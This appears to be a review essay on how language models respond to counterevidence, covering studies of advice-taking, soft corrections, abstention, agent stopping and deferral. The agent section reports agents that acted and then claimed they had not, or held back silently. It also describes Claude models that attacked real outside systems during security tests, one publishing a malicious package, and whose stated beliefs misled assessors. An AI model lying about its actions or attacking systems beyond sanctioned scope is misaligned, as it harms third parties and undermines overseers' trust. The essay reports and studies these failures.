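Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The visible answer was not new evidence, because the same model had produced it from the same question. Treating it as support counts the same evidence twice. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. It should have been larger in that case, since a different model's answer would be at least partly independent evidence.

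Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while agreeing advice raised it by about the right amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had, after a correction for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

Bayes' rule also implies that Gemma should have switched after the adviser disagreed only if its initial confidence was below the adviser's accuracy, because above that level its own answer was still more likely to be right. The last column shows the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its answer was hidden.

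| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt stated that 50 per cent was random chance, which was an explicit reason to ignore an adviser with that accuracy. Gemma still switched away from most answers in which its confidence was below 0.77. A few of these switches may be noise, because Gemma sometimes changed a hidden answer when it received no advice.

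Gemma's choices reveal little about whether it suspended judgement or jumped to the adviser's answer, because it had to choose one of two latitudes and could drop its own answer only by adopting the other. Its confidence is more informative, since suspending judgement would leave its confidence in the first answer near 0.5. When that answer was hidden, Gemma switched in 85 per cent of the trials with opposing advice, and its confidence in the first answer ended up 0.30 lower on average than it should have been. It therefore tended to move past 0.5 towards the adviser's answer. Many switches were still justified, since some of the advisers were supposedly very accurate.

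Kumaran and colleagues also used questions with four options, where a model can reject its own answer without accepting the adviser's. But they again recorded only whether the model changed its answer, not whether it switched to the adviser's. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies, and o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, though all of these models are now old.

A better test would add a "cannot tell" option and use two kinds of challenge. In the first, another model would give the other latitude as its answer. In the second, testers would tell the model being tested that the atlas it had consulted had random misprints in the figures for that region. The second challenge is a reason to choose "cannot tell" but not to choose the other latitude.

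### Objections that readers miss

A model that rejects a challenge or corrects a user must also do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond when the user is wrong. The models received requests in five languages from a supposed student or professor who wanted search terms or papers about a false statement. Only 65.3 per cent of the replies objected to the statement, and 29.4 per cent mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, which usually came first.

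The researchers separated explicit refutations, such as "is false", from indirect objections, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Indirect wording leaves readers unsure whether a claim is false or only poorly supported. All the statements were false, so a plain rebuttal was justified, but the models often wrote something closer to an undercutting remark. The study did not include merely unsupported claims, for which indirect wording would have been accurate, so it does not show whether models adapt their wording to the evidence.

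In a further experiment, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in just 46.7 per cent of cases and German speakers in 43.8 per cent, compared with 28.7 and 28.6 per cent after indirect objections. The only replies that significantly corrected Chinese speakers began with affirmation and then objected indirectly.

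The length of the models' replies probably contributed to the problem. Replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained objections. Telling readers only that an answer has lost its support is subtler than telling them it is false, so many will probably miss such a retraction in a long reply.

### Declining to answer

An assistant has reason to abstain when it loses its only source or when equally strong sources disagree, but most tests of abstention use questions the model never had adequate grounds to answer.

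Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets of this sort and tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The benchmark includes questions with missing details, false premises, unknown answers and outdated information. These call for different responses, so one overall score cannot show which of them a model handles well. If someone asks how long the drive over the bridge takes but gives no starting point, the assistant has no conclusion to withdraw and should ask for the missing detail. If someone asks why the agency closed the bridge on Monday when it did not, the assistant has evidence against the premise and should say so. Questions involving outdated information are the most similar to the frozen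 page example.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain from unsolvable problems, even though their internal states distinguish these from solvable ones. In the smaller models that Yang and Jia studied, when a model failed to retract a wrong answer, its internal state usually also represented that answer as correct. The first failure calls for a better link between the model's internal state and its output, and the second for a more accurate internal state.

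Confidence is at least part of that link. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a second round, they could also decline to answer, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option. The warning was an undercutting defeater for reasoning by elimination, because a model could no longer assume that the best of the four options was correct. It was misleading, since every question had a correct option.

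GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 per cent of the questions. The warning reduced its right answers from 63.7 to 30.0 per hundred questions and its wrong answers from 36.3 to 13.4. Losing about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones is worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, but not in a quiz. GPT-4o mostly abstained where it had been unsure in the first round. Its confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject, and at a confidence of about 77 per cent it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

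The researchers then changed confidence directly, by adding a pattern to Gemma 3 27B's internal state that distinguished its confident answers from its hesitant ones. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards confidence, while accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If the questions it answered when pushed towards confidence included all those it answered when pushed towards doubt, it got about half of the extra ones right, twice the rate of blind guessing, so doubt had made it withhold many useful answers.

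About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift of confidence between the real options and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in Gemma's confidence threshold for answering. Neither quantity includes the reason for the doubt, so abstention based on confidence alone could not show the user whether the model's source had failed or its sources disagreed.

### Agents that should stop

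An agent can do harm before it gives any answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The second task in each pair differs from the first by one change that makes it wrong to proceed. In one such task, the agent is asked to confirm that the approved version of a policy document is from 2024 and then write a briefing, but the file lists 2024 and the official registry lists 2025. To pass a pair, an agent must do the first task and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

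Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent, while the average model passed 45.7 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since. On average, models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and declined 59.1 per cent of the tasks they should have declined. A model that completed the first task in a pair was no more likely to stop in the second and, if anything, was slightly less likely to.

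Two of the eight categories resemble undercutting and rebutting, although Liu and colleagues do not use that distinction. Tool failure resembles undercutting because the agent loses its means of establishing something, and conflicting evidence resembles rebutting because one source contradicts another. The table averages the published results over the 17 models.

| Category | Pairs passed | Stopped correctly, among pairs whose first task the model completed |
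|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | 28% | 32% |

All the models except DeepSeek V3.2 passed more of the tool-failure pairs than of the conflict pairs. This is only weak evidence that agents handle undercutting better than rebuttal, because tool failures are easier to notice. A failed tool may show an error message and give no answer, so the agent has no conclusion to withdraw. To find a conflict, the agent has to compare two results that each look normal. The comparison also provides little evidence about undercutting by a source that still appears to work, such as a frozen page, which is harder to detect than a broken tool because it keeps showing a plausible status.

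In the categories where the problem emerges only during the work, 74 per cent of agents' failures to stop occurred after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. In 17.8 per cent of the tasks they should have declined, agents held back but did not tell the user, and in 2.6 per cent they took the action and then claimed they had not. Seven models pointed out that a customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after they had cancelled the flight, when the customer had already lost the seat.

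In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Signs such as the bot protection on a public software repository were rebutting evidence against the claim that the internet was simulated. News that nobody had checked the prompt's description against the network would have been undercutting evidence. Either should have been enough to stop an attack, because a model that merely suspends judgement about whether its targets are real already has reason to leave them alone. Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless published a malicious package, which 15 outside machines installed. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool outputs one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems, but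 during the incident the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11, but still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

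### Handing the question over

Deferring helps only if the other party can remove the particular doubt. A stronger model may help if the assistant doubts its own reasoning, but not if the doubt is about a frozen page and the stronger model can only read the same page.

Whether a model should act on a prediction or pass the case to a person depends partly on the losses involved, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) makes explicit. Let *w* be the loss from acting on a wrong prediction and *l* the loss from using a person's time. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*w*, so it should pass the case on when this exceeds *l*. Suppose a wasted drive to the bridge takes the user 50 minutes and a telephone call to the agency takes 5. The assistant should then call whenever its credence in its answer is below 90 per cent. The rule uses the assistant's credence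 but not the reasons for it, so it does not distinguish a frozen page from a tie.

The models in that study did not follow such a rule consistently. Some overestimated their accuracy and acted on predictions in cases they should have referred to others, while some underestimated it and referred cases they could have handled. These differences were not associated with a model's size or architecture, and they appeared even among models of the same family. Replacing one model with another from the same developer could therefore greatly increase or reduce the number of cases a company's staff have to review.

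Explicit confidence thresholds help models decide when to defer, but the wording of the instruction matters. In the final part of the confidence study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to ask an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice whenever their confidence was below a stated level. Models weighed their confidence against the threshold much as instructed. But with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B sought advice less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma sought advice more than 80 per cent of the time at a threshold of 100 per cent. A model can therefore defer rarely because it misunderstands the instruction as well as because it is overconfident.

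*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their scores. A request for help is therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed the value of the help or found a defeater.

The wording of a model's own reasoning can be enough to make it defer. *Nudgeability* (2026) stopped open-weight models partway through a problem, inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt, and let them decide whether to answer or use a tool. The text before the inserted sentence was the same in both cases. In all 18 combinations of model and task, models delegated more often after doubt than after confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points.

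The inserted sentence contained no evidence about the problem, so ideally the models would have ignored it, or at least delegated the problems they would otherwise get wrong. They did not choose well. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several implicit steps, they changed their decisions somewhat more often on the right problems in every experiment. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, they changed them more often on the wrong problems in five of nine experiments. The models that reacted most to the sentence were not noticeably better at choosing. Similarly, Theron's planted doubts led models to repair mistakes but also to abandon sound steps.

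*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a more principled rule for when to hand a problem to a stronger model. While a weaker model works on the problem, the system keeps updating its estimate of the probability that the model will succeed. It hands the problem over when the expected harm from an error is large enough to justify the extra computation. Because the estimate changes during the work, the system can respond when reasoning that started well goes wrong.

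Asking for help when the estimated chance of success is low works better for doubts about the model's reasoning than for doubts about its sources. An assistant that correctly reads a page that is no longer updated and draws the obvious conclusion shows no sign of struggling, so its estimate may stay too high for it to ask for help. To catch such cases, the estimate would also have to account for when the page was last updated.
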